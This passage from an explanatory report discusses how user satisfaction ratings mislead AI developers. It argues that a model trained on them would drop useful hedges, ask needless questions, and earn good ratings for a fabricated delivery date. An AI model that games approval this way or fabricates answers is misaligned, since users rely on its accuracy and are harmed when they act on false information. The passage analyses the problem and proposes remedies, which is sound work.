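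Ratings can also mislead a developer about the other kinds of hesitation. In the 2024 experiment, personal hedges made people's answers more accurate but made them less willing to use the system. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised satisfaction, but people also accepted more faulty recommendations. A model trained only on such ratings would learn to drop useful hedges and to ask questions whether or not they were necessary.

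Developers do not train on satisfaction alone, and Nahar and colleagues' participants had nothing at stake. A buyer who had relied on a fabricated delivery date would presumably rate the answer far below 3.0 once the production line had stopped. Developers can therefore collect ratings after the outcome is known, or replace them with a penalty for errors wherever someone can check the answer. A company that asks its staff to rate an AI system can likewise wait for the goods-in log before counting their ratings.
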